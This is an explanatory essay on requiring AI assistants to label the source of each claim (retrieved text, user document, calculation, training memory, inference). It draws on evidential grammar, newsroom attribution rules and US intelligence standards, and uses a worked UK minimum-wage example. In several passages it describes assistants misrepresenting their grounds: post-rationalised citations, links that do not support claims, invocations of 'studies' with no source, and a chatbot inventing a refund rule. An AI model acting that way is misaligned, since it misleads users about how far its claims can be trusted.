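# Standards for marking the epistemic source of each claim in AI-generated answers

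## What a source label on each claim would say

An answer from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude often combines material from web pages the assistant fetched, documents the user uploaded, arithmetic, facts learned in training, and conclusions drawn from the rest. The assistant's prose usually presents all of this material in the same way. A source label is a short mark on one statement, or claim, that shows what the claim is based on. Some languages have grammatical marks of this kind, called evidentials, but English does not. Under the proposal, regulators or industry would require assistants to label the source of each claim.

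*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer flying to a funeral about a refund rule that did not exist. The airline was liable for the misinformation. Brink and colleagues argue that if the airline had known where the reply came from, it could have checked the reply against its real policy.

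### How an assistant puts an answer together

An AI assistant is built around a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time, each conditioned on all the text so far. During training, the developer adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts its training text well. This process also stores facts in the weights. Brink and colleagues explain that no single weight encodes a fact, and that recall comes from patterns spread across many weights. The weights also don't contain a list of which document each fact came from. This store of facts is the model's training memory (researchers call it parametric knowledge), and the model uses it whenever it produces a claim that isn't in the text it was given.

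Everything else reaches the model as text. When a user uploads a document, the software around the model converts it to text and adds it to the question. The software may also run a search and add passages from the pages it finds, which is called retrieval. If the question needs arithmetic, the model can write a request to a calculator, and the software runs it and adds the result. The model then writes its answer using all this text. It can also combine two statements to produce a third that appears in neither, which is called inference. The weights influence the whole answer, even when the model copies a figure from a page, so the "source" of a claim means its dominant source.

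*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a retrieved page covers something the model also met in training, text read from the page looks the same as text recalled from the weights. Reading the answer more carefully does not help. The software's logs list the pages that went in, but *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) notes that a log entry for a document does not show that the document supported the claim. Another test is to delete the page and see whether the answer changes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) found that such tests mislead when the weights also hold the fact, because the answer stays the same without the page, and a page that fully supports the claim can score close to zero.

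Another way to label a claim is to ask the model where it came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models and simple facts. When given a sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France, the models answered "Paris" and named the document as their source, but when the sentence was about melting snow, they gave the same answer and named their own knowledge. Swapping the document after the answer never changed what the models reported, while copying in the internal state from a different run changed the report in every eligible case. The report therefore depends on a trace of the earlier computation, which is mildly encouraging for source labels. However, the experiments did not establish whether the trace marks a document the model used or merely one it had available, and they did not test how accurate such reports are in ordinary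 retrieval.

### A worked answer

Take a worker in the UK who uploads a payslip showing £480 for 40 hours and asks whether the pay is lawful. The assistant fetches a government page on the minimum wage, sends a division to its calculator, and replies:

> Your payslip shows £480 for 40 hours' work. The minimum wage for workers aged 21 and over is £12.71 an hour. Your pay comes to £12.00 an hour. Employers must keep pay records for at least six years. It looks as though you are being underpaid.

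Nothing in the wording separates the five claims. With labels, the same answer looks like this:

| Short name | Claim | Source label | How the worker could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip claim | The payslip shows £480 for 40 hours | User's document | Look at the payslip |
| Rate claim | The minimum wage at 21 and over is £12.71 an hour | Retrieved text | Open the page and check its date |
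| Hourly claim | The pay comes to £12.00 an hour | Calculation | Divide 480 by 40 |
| Records claim | Employers must keep pay records for at least six years | Training memory | Look it up; the assistant did not |
| Underpayment claim | The worker seems underpaid | Inference | Ask what the conclusion assumes |

Readers can use the label to choose which check in the last column to make. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes a similar routine for AI-written memos about companies, in which the type of claim determines the first check: reported values are compared with official data, computed changes are recalculated, and narrative statements are compared with the source text. Whether a figure was looked up or calculated can matter even when it appears on an official page. In the UK government's guidance, *Employers and the minimum wage*, an example worker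 receives £505 for 40 hours, which the guidance gives as £12.67 an hour. The correct figure is £12.63. Both are below the legal minimum, so the error is harmless there, but an assistant could repeat £12.67 with the accurate label "retrieved text" and still give the wrong figure.

The rate claim is correct. The Low Pay Commission's *National Living Wage increases to £12.71 per hour* (2026) confirms that the rate has applied since 1 April 2026. The records claim is also correct, since regulation 59 of *The National Minimum Wage Regulations 2015* sets a period of six years. But it is risky to take from training memory, because a model trained on text about several different periods could produce a wrong number just as fluently. HMRC's *Records, evidence, powers and offences*, the tax authority's manual, dates the six-year rule to 1 April 2021; before that the minimum was three years. For other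 employment records, LITRG, a UK tax charity, lists four years for pension opt-outs and up to forty for certain health and safety records.

The underpayment claim assumes that the worker is 21 or over and that £480 is pay before tax, but the answer established neither. The minimum for workers aged 18 to 20 is £10.85 an hour, more than a pound below what this worker earned, so the same payslip would be lawful. Money deducted for income tax and National Insurance counts towards the minimum wage, so if £480 is what reached the worker's bank account, the pay before deductions may well exceed the £508.40 that 40 hours at £12.71 requires. A label that listed both assumptions would be more useful than the word "inference" alone.

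How detailed the labels should be is therefore an open question. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) gave four commercial systems a paragraph from a fictional company's quarterly report and asked for the company's revenue. One system repeated the figure, one quoted it with its surrounding words, one rounded it, and one rephrased the sentence, treating "revenue" and "total revenue" as the same thing. An ordinary check would mark all four as supported. Sarkar and colleagues want readers to see whether a claim is a quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction, or a deduction that needs an extra assumption. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a training method for roughly this kind of label, which links each sentence of an answer to source sentences and tags it as quotation, compression or inference. They found that models did well on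 quotation but poorly on inference. That weakness matters for the payslip answer because the worker is most likely to act on the inference.

Labeling is harder when an assistant saves notes from earlier conversations. Companies call these notes "memory", but they are text stored separately from the weights. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes what a system has seen about a user from what it has concluded about them, and argues that interfaces should preserve the difference. If the worker once gave their age as 24, the age is user input. If the assistant guessed it from a remark about graduating, the underpayment claim rests on a guess, and a "user input" label would be wrong.

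### Citations, confidence scores and AI-generated labels

A citation points from a claim to a particular document or passage. A source label gives the kind of basis the claim has, which may not be a document. The hourly claim, for example, needs a label, but there is nothing to cite for it beyond the division. Even when a claim has a citation, the label may name a different basis. Suppose the assistant wrote the records claim from training memory and then attached a link to the government's guidance, which is called a post-rationalised citation. The link works and the page supports the claim, but the accurate label is still "training memory" because the page played no part in producing the claim. Many citations have a more basic fault, which is that they do not support the claim at all. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with assistants, warns that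 a link can appear without supporting the claim, and that phrases invoking "studies" or "experts" can appear with no retrievable source behind them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) separates five conditions that current systems often conflate, none of which a source label covers by itself: a citation is present, the source is relevant, it supports the claim, it contradicts the claim, or the answer omits evidence.

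A source label is different from a confidence score, which estimates how likely a claim is to be true. A claim taken from retrieved text can be false, even when one recalled from training memory is correct. HEY Growth Hub's *The National Minimum Wage*, a page on a business-support site, uses a minimum wage of £6.31 in its worked example and gives three years as the period for keeping pay records. An assistant that repeated the three-year rule could label the claim accurately and cite a passage that fully supports it, but the worker would still have the wrong rule. The six-year claim, recalled from training memory without a cited source, is correct. In Brink and colleagues' experiments on small open models, answering from the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70%, but answering from the right one did not guarantee a correct answer. The label therefore gives some information about reliability,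 but a reader who relies on it alone to decide whether a claim is true will sometimes be misled.

An AI-generated label is a notice that AI produced the content. On the payslip answer, it would apply equally to all five claims, so it would give the worker no reason to check one before another. If the worker then made the same five points in a letter to their employer, written in their own words, the notice would no longer apply. The source labels would still apply, because the hourly figure would still come from a division and the six years from a model's training memory.

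### Forms the requirement could take

Labels can be visible or machine-readable. A visible label is a word, colour or icon beside the sentence. A machine-readable label sits in a data record attached to the answer, where an auditor or another program can process it. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues for machine-readable labels because a model can fabricate an annotation written as text, whereas anyone can follow a structured pointer and check whether the source supports the claim. The paper concedes that a system could still return a false pointer. A record that only auditors open also does little to help a worker decide whether to confront an employer. A system could use both forms, with software generating the visible label from the record.

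Ozturk and Aydiner propose one such record, an open specification that links the claims in an answer to evidence. Its most useful feature here is that when the system cannot produce a measurement, the record must contain an explicit "unavailable" and a reason, never a zero or a default score. A similar rule for source labels would allow "source unknown", which may often be the only honest label. Both authors belong to the organisation that develops the software they describe. They do not present the record as proof that an answer is true or that the model relied on the evidence listed.

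A rule could cover all claims or only some, and scholarly publishing is already moving towards partial coverage. COUNTER's *Standards for Provenance, Attribution, and Usage in the AI Ecosystem* (2026) summarises workshops that the usage-statistics body COUNTER and the standards organisation NISO held with publishers, librarians and AI developers. It proposes a "minimum provenance payload", a set of fields that would accompany each article a publisher supplies to an AI system: a persistent identifier, a digital fingerprint of the content, a signature, the time of access and the version. *Making AI Use of Scholarly Content Traceable, Measurable, and Trustworthy* (Carpenter, Mellins-Cohen and Westin, 2026) also suggests a standard display, so that researchers would recognise a reference in an AI answer as readily as one in a journal. These proposals concern retrieved content. The workshops set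 aside what models remember from training, and COUNTER calls attribution within a base model "currently intractable".

A rule confined to retrieved text would label only one of the five claims in the payslip answer. Extending it to the user's document and the calculator, which also leave traces in the software's logs, would label three. The remaining two, the records claim and the underpayment claim, are the hardest for the worker to check and the most likely to mislead. Unless the rule defined what a missing label means, the worker could not tell whether an unlabelled claim came from training memory or the system had failed to label it. The rule could instead be limited to claims that could change a reader's decision. It would then cover the underpayment claim, but somebody would have to decide whether the records claim qualified.

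A requirement to label sources could come from a law or from a voluntary standard. A law could bind companies that would rather not comply, but it would need definitions of "claim" and "source" precise enough to enforce. A standards body can start with looser definitions. In NISO's *For AI Systems, Provenance Is Fundamental to Building Knowledge, Trust, and Assessment* (2026), executive director Todd Carpenter favoured a pilot over a dedicated working group because the technology was changing quickly, and hoped for a workable approach in months rather than years. Legislators could later write a tested standard into law, or hospitals and public agencies could require it in any assistant they buy.

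## How languages mark the source of information

Evidentiality is the marking of how a speaker knows what they are saying. English speakers can mark this with words such as "apparently" or "reportedly", but they don't have to. Languages with evidentials mark it in the grammar, usually with a verb ending. Alexandra Aikhenvald, who surveyed these systems in 2004, estimated that about a quarter of languages have them. Speakers of these languages label the source of ordinary statements, and in some of the languages they must. This is close to what the proposed rule would require of assistants.

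### Endings in Turkish, Quechua and Tuyuca

Turkish has two past-tense endings, which linguists write as -DI and -mIş because the vowels change to match the verb. According to the handbook chapter *Evidentials and cognition*, speakers choose between them in every past-tense sentence. They typically use -DI for events they witnessed and -mIş for events they heard about or worked out. Peruvian Quechua has a three-way contrast, and Tuyuca, a language of Colombia, has five forms. *Evidentiality in language and cognition* (Papafragou, Li and colleagues, 2007) reproduces the Quechua examples below from David Weber's work and the Tuyuca ones from Janet Barnes's.

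| Language | Sentence | Translation | What the ending adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Ali gel-di | Ali came | I witnessed it |
| Turkish | Ali gel-miş | Ali came | I heard about it or worked it out |
| Quechua | wañu-nqa-paq-mi | It will die | I assert it |
| Quechua | wañu-nqa-paq-shi | It will die | Someone told me |
| Quechua | wañu-nqa-paq-chi | It will die | Perhaps |
| Tuyuca | díiga apé-wi | He played football | I saw him |
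| Tuyuca | díiga apé-ti | He played football | I heard the game but did not see it |
| Tuyuca | díiga apé-yi | He played football | I have seen evidence that he played |
| Tuyuca | díiga apé-yigi | He played football | Someone else told me |
| Tuyuca | díiga apé-hĩyi | He played football | It is reasonable to assume so |

Thomas Willett compared 32 languages in 1988 and found that their endings mark three basic kinds of source: direct perception, reports from other people, and reasoning. Larger systems mostly subdivide these. Tuyuca, for example, has different endings for sight and hearing, and for mere assumptions and conclusions drawn from visible traces. Some languages have one form for hearsay and another, the quotative, for direct quotation. This is roughly the difference between labelling a claim "retrieved text" and quoting the passage. Some sources that people care about never appear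 as endings, and Papafragou and colleagues mention legal edicts, parental advice and gut feeling as examples.

Even an obligatory system covers only some statements. The Turkish rule applies to past events, so a speaker describing the present or the future does not have to make this choice.

### Source, certainty and surprise

Linguists usually distinguish evidentiality from epistemic modality, which is the marking of how sure the speaker is. "I hear that it's raining" gives a source, while "it's definitely raining" gives a degree of certainty. The two are easy to confuse because people tend to trust what they have seen over what they have heard. Listeners will also assume that someone who says "I hear that it's raining" hasn't looked outside, since a speaker who had looked would have used the stronger form. The Quechua endings in the table show how close the two can be, since -chi is translated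 simply as "perhaps".

Papafragou and colleagues accept that direct perception generally ranks above indirect evidence, but they see no reason to rank either reports or reasoning above the other. In their example, an expert's inference about where a wine comes from may be better than the seller's word, but a novice's won't be. Similarly, a sound deduction in an assistant's answer can be more reliable than a sentence from a carelessly written web page.

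The indirect Turkish ending -mIş also marks surprise, a use linguists call mirativity. *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?* (Tosun, Vaid and Geraci, 2013) lists four uses of the ending: inference, hearsay, unexpected events, and stories set outside ordinary reality, such as folktales, jokes and dreams. A sentence with this ending that says someone ate a large breakfast can mean that the speaker was told about it, inferred it from the leftovers, or was surprised to discover it. Listeners use the situation to work out which is meant. A reader of an assistant's answer has much less context, so one label with four meanings would be of little use.

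Turkish grammar makes speakers choose between a direct past-tense ending and an indirect one, -mIş, but speakers decide for themselves what counts as having seen an event. In Ünal, Pinto and colleagues (2016), *Monitoring sources of event memories*, twelve Turkish speakers described photographs, some showing an event under way and others only its aftermath. For the aftermath photographs, speakers used -mIş in 64% of their past-tense descriptions and the direct ending in the other 36%. They were more likely to use the direct ending when the aftermath made the event obvious, as with a woman standing beside a floating soap bubble. The researchers also asked 24 English speakers whether they had "seen" or "inferred" each event, and those judgments correlated with the Turkish endings (r = 0.62).

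Trust in the source also affects the choice of ending. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to finish sentences that began "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water..." or "According to the lady next door, the water...". In both cases the speaker has the information secondhand, so an ending that marked only the type of source would be equally common in both. Nearly three in ten completions used neither ending. Among the rest, however, -DI made up 68% after trustworthy sources and 52% after untrustworthy ones. Evidentials are therefore an awkward model for source labels, because in ordinary use a mark of source tends to become a mark of confidence. A rule for assistants would have to define its labels by source alone, and auditors would have to check whether assistants were using them to signal confidence.

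### Wrong forms and what a listener can deny

A Turkish speaker who says *Ali gel-di* ("Ali came") can be wrong about whether Ali came or about how they know. If Ali did come but the speaker only heard about it, the speaker has misled the listener about the grounds for the report, because *-di* marks direct experience. A post-rationalised citation misleads readers in much the same way.

When a claim turns out to be false, listeners may well accuse a speaker who used the witnessed ending of lying, but consider one who used the hearsay ending merely misinformed. This gives speakers a reason to choose the weaker form. In Nanti, a language of the Peruvian Amazon, Lev Michael recorded a mother answering questions about how her young daughter was burned. She used a marker meaning roughly "presumably", which deflected responsibility for the accident. A company could similarly deflect responsibility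 for a false claim by labelling it "retrieved text" and pointing to the page.

An evidential also behaves differently from an ordinary part of the sentence. If a listener answers *Ali gel-miş* with "That's not true", the listener is denying that Ali came, not that the speaker heard about it. According to Martina Faller's 2002 analysis of Cuzco Quechua, a speaker can attach the reporting ending to a statement and then say that the statement is false, without contradiction, because the ending presents the statement as someone else's. On Faller's account, the ending changes what the speaker is doing with the sentence and adds nothing to the event the sentence describes. Linguists disagree about whether this holds for every language, and some analyse the evidentials of other languages as closer to the English "must", which is part of the claim itself.

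Faller's kind of analysis is the more useful guide for source labels. "The minimum wage is £12.71" and "this figure came from a retrieved page" are separate statements, and either can be false while the other is true. Readers should be able to dispute the label without disputing the claim, which is hard if the assistant works the label into its prose.

### Does compulsory marking improve memory for sources?

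There is only weak evidence that people who must mark their sources become better at keeping track of them. Such an effect would be an argument for making labels compulsory.

Papafragou and colleagues tested 64 Korean-speaking children aged three and four. Korean has an ending for direct evidence, -e, and one for hearsay, -tay, and children start using both by about age two. In the main test, one cartoon character looked inside a box and another heard a whispered description of the contents. A voice from behind a curtain then said what was in the box, using one of the endings, and the child had to pick the speaker. The children were right 61% of the time for -e and 52% for -tay, where guessing would give 50%. Only the four-year-olds' score on -e was reliably better than chance. All eight adults in a control group answered every question correctly.

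Yet the children could reason about sources when the endings weren't involved. They could report whether they had seen an object or been told about it, and could pick out which of two puppets knew what was in a cupboard. English-speaking children of the same age did about as well, so growing up with evidentials had given the Korean children no visible advantage. The Korean children had also learned to produce the right ending in conversation without much understanding of it. The same risk applies to language models, which can learn to attach source labels fluently without keeping track of where their claims come from.

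Other work with children is more favourable to an effect of language. Tosun and Vaid, in *Evidentiality in discourse*, describe a comparison in which Turkish four-year-olds remembered sources better than English-speaking ones, with the gap gone by age six. Tosun and colleagues give the scores as 40.3% and 24.1%, but these come from two separate studies. Ünal and colleagues object that nobody had tested the two groups together, and that the children had to remember which of two people had stated a fact, which the Turkish ending does not encode. Baer, Langenhoff and colleagues have since compared the two groups directly in *Anticipating disagreement enhances source memory in English- and Turkish-speaking preschool children*, testing 160 children aged three and four. When children expected their listener to disagree, they were better at remembering that they had seen something than that they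 had been told it. Turkish speakers showed this pattern at both ages and English speakers only at four. This is consistent with a modest effect of language, although expecting disagreement mattered in both groups.

The adult studies point in different directions. Tosun and colleagues had participants read 30 sentences, half in firsthand form and half in non-firsthand form, and gave them a surprise memory test five minutes later. The English non-firsthand sentences contained a word such as "reportedly". The figures show how often participants remembered the form of a sentence that they recognised:

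| Group | Firsthand | Non-firsthand |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Turkish speakers, tested in Turkish | 64.6% | 42.2% |
| 29 Turkish–English bilinguals, tested in Turkish | 67.4% | 39.6% |
| 21 English speakers, tested in English | 62.3% | 66.0% |

The Turkish readers were no better than the English readers on firsthand sentences and much worse on non-firsthand ones, which they tended to misremember as firsthand. A second experiment tested 27 bilinguals in both languages. They remembered the non-firsthand form 67.5% of the time in English and 42.4% in Turkish, so the difference can't come from one group having better memories. The researchers attribute it to Turkish speakers habitually discounting secondhand information and paying less attention to it.

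Ünal and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. English readers had to remember whether an extra word was there, while Turkish readers had to remember which of two short endings they had seen. Tosun and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection and replied that the two Turkish endings are equally noticeable, yet readers remembered one better than the other. Their reply explains the difference in memory for the two Turkish endings more convincingly than the difference between Turkish and English readers.

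Ünal and colleagues avoided the problem by using photographs instead of sentences. Their 48 English and 48 Turkish speakers studied the photographs, some of which showed only an event's aftermath, and later judged whether they had seen the event itself. Participants got the source wrong 36% of the time, and the two groups were equally accurate. The result was the same for another 100 people who received more training and feedback.

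The photograph task is the better test of whether compulsory marking trains people to track their own sources, and it showed no such effect. The sentence task is closer to what readers of labelled text do. Its results raise the possibility that a small mark on every sentence is easier to overlook than an occasional "reportedly", but the design cannot separate the effect of the mark being compulsory from the effect of its size.

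### Language models and marks of source

Karakaş and Şimşek tested ten open models on their Turkish task, the largest with 32 billion parameters, using 200 sentences and three kinds of prompt. When the models could fill the gap freely, nine of the ten produced a usable ending less than half the time, and one of them never did. Gemma-3-27B gave the clearest result. When told to use the past tense, it chose -DI 98% of the time after trustworthy sources and 85% of the time after untrustworthy ones. Most of the others showed no reliable shift, and one shifted significantly in the wrong direction with the free prompt.

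In the third format, the models chose between two given words. The researchers counted -DI as correct after a trustworthy source and -mIş as correct after an untrustworthy one. The models that answered scored between 50% and 58%, close to chance, but human completions scored the same way also come to 58%. The best model on this measure, Gemma-2-9B, shifted by 16 points between the two conditions, about as much as humans did. The main weakness is inconsistency, since the same model shifted by only two points under the past-tense prompt. None of the ten models is close to today's strongest systems, so the results are weak evidence about the assistants most people use.

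*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 model configurations, including versions of the commercial models GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model read about a situation and estimated the probability of a statement, with and without one new piece of information. For instance, if the ground is wet, it has probably rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The new information followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the first phrase, it moved the average estimate by 16 to 29 points in the appropriate direction. "Someone said that" reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations.

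Most of these models discount hearsay a little. Jhang had no human estimates for comparison, so we don't know whether the discount is large enough. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the average movement fell by 5.4 points from 25.3, but the share of estimates that moved in the wrong direction rose from 9.2% to 11.7%. A sensible reader who distrusts a report gives it less weight, but has no reason to conclude the opposite.

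The wording of an attribution also affects how persuasive a claim is to a language model. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented 18 open models with false statements, such as London being the capital of France, in 19 styles, using a scheme that separates evidentiality from certainty. Appeals to authority ("According to the World Factbook") were among the more persuasive styles, and reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes") were among the least. An assistant reading a page could therefore give extra weight to a false claim because the page attributes it to an impressive source.

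These studies test how models respond to source markers in text they read. Labelling an answer instead requires access to where the model's own claims came from. The experiment described earlier, in which models named either a document or their own knowledge as the source of "Paris", comes closer to testing this.

### The payslip answer in evidential terms

The categories fit some of the five claims in the payslip answer well. The rate claim is a report, since the assistant took it from a government page. The payslip claim is the closest to direct perception, but only if it is limited to what the document says. The assistant read for itself that the payslip shows 40 hours, but the claim that the employee actually worked 40 hours is the employer's report. An assistant that moves from the first claim to the second should change the label.

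Willett's category of reasoning would cover both the hourly claim and the underpayment claim. That is too coarse for the worker, who can redo the division in seconds but cannot check the underpayment claim without knowing that it assumes an age. Tuyuca's endings are more useful here, because -yi marks conclusions drawn from evidence and -hĩyi marks reasonable assumptions, which is where the underpayment claim belongs. None of these systems has an ending just for arithmetic, presumably because people seldom need one in conversation. Assistants often do calculations, so their labels need a separate category for calculated results.

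The claim that employers must keep pay records for at least six years came from training memory and is the hardest to classify. There is a good case for calling it hearsay, because the model never observed an employer's duties and whatever it absorbed about them came from texts that people wrote. The model can't name the text, but hearsay endings often cover things that "people say", with no particular speaker in mind. However, a hearsay label implies that somebody made the claim, which may be untrue when it comes from training memory. When Air Canada's chatbot described a refund rule that did not exist, adding "reportedly" would have made the error worse by suggesting that the rule had a source.

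Calling it inference, perhaps with the Tuyuca ending for reasonable assumptions, avoids that problem, because a model can generalise from its training texts to a sentence that none of them contained. But when someone says "I worked it out", the listener can normally ask how and examine the premises. The worker can't find premises to examine in the model's weights. The model may also have reproduced the six-year rule almost word for word from a legal guide, in which case "inference" would be wrong.

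People have a comparable kind of knowledge, the facts they learned long ago from sources they have forgotten. Faller reports that Cuzco Quechua speakers can use their strongest ending, -mi, for some shared knowledge they never witnessed, if they have the best grounds one could expect for that type of fact. Lojban, a constructed language, has a separate marker for what the speaker knows through their culture. A separate marker is closer to what assistants need. The Quechua convention would be a bad one to copy because it would give the records claim the same mark as something the assistant had just read.

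Training memory is therefore best given its own label, separate from hearsay and inference. Karakaş and Şimşek also list it separately, alongside retrieved documents, inference and unsupported generation. But when a model writes "six years" without looking anything up, there may be no way to tell whether it is recalling a text or making up a plausible number. The label "not looked up" would be accurate in both cases and give the worker a reason to check, whereas "from training" would overstate what is known about the source.

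### What depends on a human speaker

Some features of evidential systems would work equally well in AI-generated answers. The 32 languages in Willett's survey suggest that a handful of categories is enough for everyday use, and an assistant could use about as few labels, though its categories would differ. When labels are obligatory, readers come to expect them and will infer something from a missing one, much as a Turkish listener takes a bare -DI as a sign that the speaker witnessed the event.

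Other features depend on abilities that people have and assistants may lack. A Turkish speaker choosing between -DI and -mIş can usually remember whether they were present at the event. Their memory is fallible, as the 36% error rate with photographs shows, but they have some record of the experience. The software around a model can keep a far better record of retrieved pages and calculations than human memory could. It has no equivalent record for claims produced from the model's weights, and a label chosen by the model would be a self-report of uncertain accuracy.

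Speakers who claim to have witnessed something they only heard about risk their reputation with people they will meet again, which is a large part of why speakers use evidentials truthfully. A model answering a stranger's question has no such reputation to protect. Any comparable pressure would have to fall on the company that runs the assistant, and someone outside the conversation would have to discover that the source label was wrong.

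## Attribution rules in journalism and intelligence analysis

News organisations have written rules on when reporters must say where a statement came from. Editors can make reporters show that they followed these rules, and it is often editors who discover that a source label is wrong. US intelligence agencies have more detailed rules for their analysts, along with formal reviews. The two sets of rules are the closest working examples in English of what a labelling rule would require of AI assistants, and both leave many statements unlabelled by design.

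### When reporters must name a source

In its 2008 handbook, Reuters tells reporters to source every statement in every story, except established facts, information clearly in the public domain (such as court documents) and events its own staff saw. The Associated Press (AP) guide *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* has a narrower rule, which requires reporters to attribute disputable facts that AP did not witness, gather or confirm on its own. The BBC's editorial guidelines similarly ask for attribution when the BBC cannot corroborate a claim.

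Under AP's rule, a reporter can drop the attribution for a statement after confirming it. If a union official says that a factory has closed, the reporter attributes the claim to the official. If the reporter then drives to the factory and finds it shut, the story can state the closure as fact. Readers can therefore infer that AP vouches for any unattributed sentence in its stories. An unlabelled sentence from an assistant carries no such guarantee, so a rule that let assistants omit attribution without checking the claim would mislead people.

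Reuters tells its reporters that they are responsible for the statements they quote, even when they name the speaker, and that repeating another outlet's report does not excuse an inaccurate or defamatory story. The same principle would suit AI assistants. With a "retrieved text" label, readers would know where to look, but the company behind the assistant would still be responsible for repeating the claim.

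Reuters also requires attribution to be specific. Reporters must give the source of a contentious statement every time it appears. One-line news alerts give the source in a word or two, as in the handbook's mock example "CAESAR STABBED - REUTERS WITNESS". Reporters may not cite "informed sources", because any source worth quoting is informed, and they may not write "sources" when they have only one. By the same standard, the label "web sources" on an assistant's claim would be too vague.

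Some journalists want less attribution than this. Mitchell (2003) described a range of newsroom views in *Attribution and Sourcing*. The strictest reporters attribute everything they don't know first-hand or from "established knowledge". The most relaxed verify the story, disclose all their sources to the editor and attribute only what the reader needs to know, because constant attribution makes prose hard to read. Mitchell asked whether footnotes or website archives could ease this conflict. An assistant has an advantage because its software can hide a source label until the reader asks for it.

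### What counts as common knowledge

The exemptions for "established" and undisputed facts leave a lot to judgment. An editor can judge each story individually, but an auditor of AI assistants would need a test that works across millions of answers.

The exemption for obvious statements is the easiest to copy. In an example from Reuters, a sentence reporting that losing half its army is a serious blow to Rome does not need "military analysts said" at the end. The attribution adds clutter and a little unearned authority. An assistant could leave similarly obvious remarks unlabelled without depriving the reader of useful information.

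The public-domain exemption is riskier. The six-year rule for pay records in the payslip answer is in published regulations, so a Reuters reporter could probably state it without attribution. But the reporter must still get the rule right, and a sceptical editor could ask them to open the regulations. An assistant that writes "six years" from training memory has not opened them. The free availability of a fact is a reason for the assistant to look it up.

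AP's word "disputable" has a different weakness. A model could get the six-year period wrong even though people who know the regulations don't dispute it. The exemption should therefore depend on the type of claim, not on how confident the model seems. One workable version would exempt general statements that almost any adult reader already accepts, but never figures, dates, legal duties or statements about identifiable people. It would leave "Paris is the capital of France" unlabelled but require labels on every claim in the payslip answer.

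### Unnamed and single sources

Newsrooms have stricter rules for sources readers cannot check. AP allows anonymous material only if it is information, not opinion, is vital to the report, comes from a reliable source and is unavailable any other way. A manager must approve it, and AP routinely requires more than one independent source. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' code, reporters should reserve anonymity for people who may face danger or retribution, and should explain why they granted it.

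Reuters' 2008 handbook ranks the agency's own staff at the scene first, then named sources, then unnamed ones, with preference among the unnamed for people with real authority over the matter. A story that rests on one anonymous source needs a supervisor's approval, and a note of that approval goes out with the copy to inform the editing desks. A later edition, *Standards & Values*, keeps the approval requirement but softens the preference for named sources from "always" to "in most circumstances".

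AP's condition that the information be unavailable any other way could apply directly to claims an assistant makes from training memory. Readers are least able to check these claims, and an assistant with a search tool often has an alternative. A rule could require the assistant to try retrieval before it states a figure or a legal duty from memory, and to label the claim as not looked up only if the search fails. This would make answers slower and more expensive, but it would help the worker more than just labeling the claim as unchecked.

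Some evidence suggests that approval rules reduce anonymous sourcing. *The New York Times* tightened its policy in March 2016, requiring editors to approve anonymity and at least one editor to know the source's identity. According to IJNet's *What every journalist should know about anonymous sources*, by July the paper's standards editor was reporting a drop of around 30% in anonymous sourcing. The figure comes from the newspaper itself and doesn't show whether its stories became more accurate.

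### Separating information from judgment

News agencies mostly keep reporters' own conclusions out of news stories, so they rarely have to label them. Reuters tells its journalists to avoid unattributed opinion, so a reporter who thinks the worker is underpaid would find an employment lawyer to say so. This doesn't suit an assistant, whose users often want its conclusion. It wouldn't suit intelligence analysts either, since their main job is to draw conclusions from incomplete information.

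The rules for US intelligence analysts grew out of two failures: the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004 Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the intelligence agencies and required it to set standards for analysis. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203. *Analytic Standards* sets out nine "tradecraft" standards, one of which requires analysts to distinguish collected information from their own assumptions and judgments.

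ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition used to frame or support an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when the argument hinges on it or when it bridges an important gap in the information. They should also explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. Rewritten this way, the assistant's conclusion about the payslip might read:

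> We judge that you are being underpaid, assuming you are 21 or over and £480 is your pay before tax. If you are 18 to 20, your pay is above the minimum. If £480 is what reached your bank account, your pay before tax may also be above the minimum.

This is longer than the original "It looks as though you are being underpaid", but it gives the worker two facts to check before confronting the employer.

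ICD 203 also separates the basis of a claim from its probability. Analysts must express likelihood in fixed terms, such as "likely" (55–80%) and "very likely" (80–95%). They may also state their confidence in a judgment, which can reflect the quantity and quality of the sources, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood. Turkish speakers combine the two when they choose a past-tense ending partly by how much they trust the source. A labelling rule could follow ICD 203 by keeping probability estimates out of the source label.

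### Citing what a judgment depends on

A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), covers citations. An analyst must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or "a specific aspect of analysis" depends on one. The endnote identifies the originator, date and page, and should point to the most original source available. Analysts also describe the quality of individual sources, including their age, their access to the information, and possible bias or deception. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to summarize the whole set of sources and explain which ones matter most and where they conflict.

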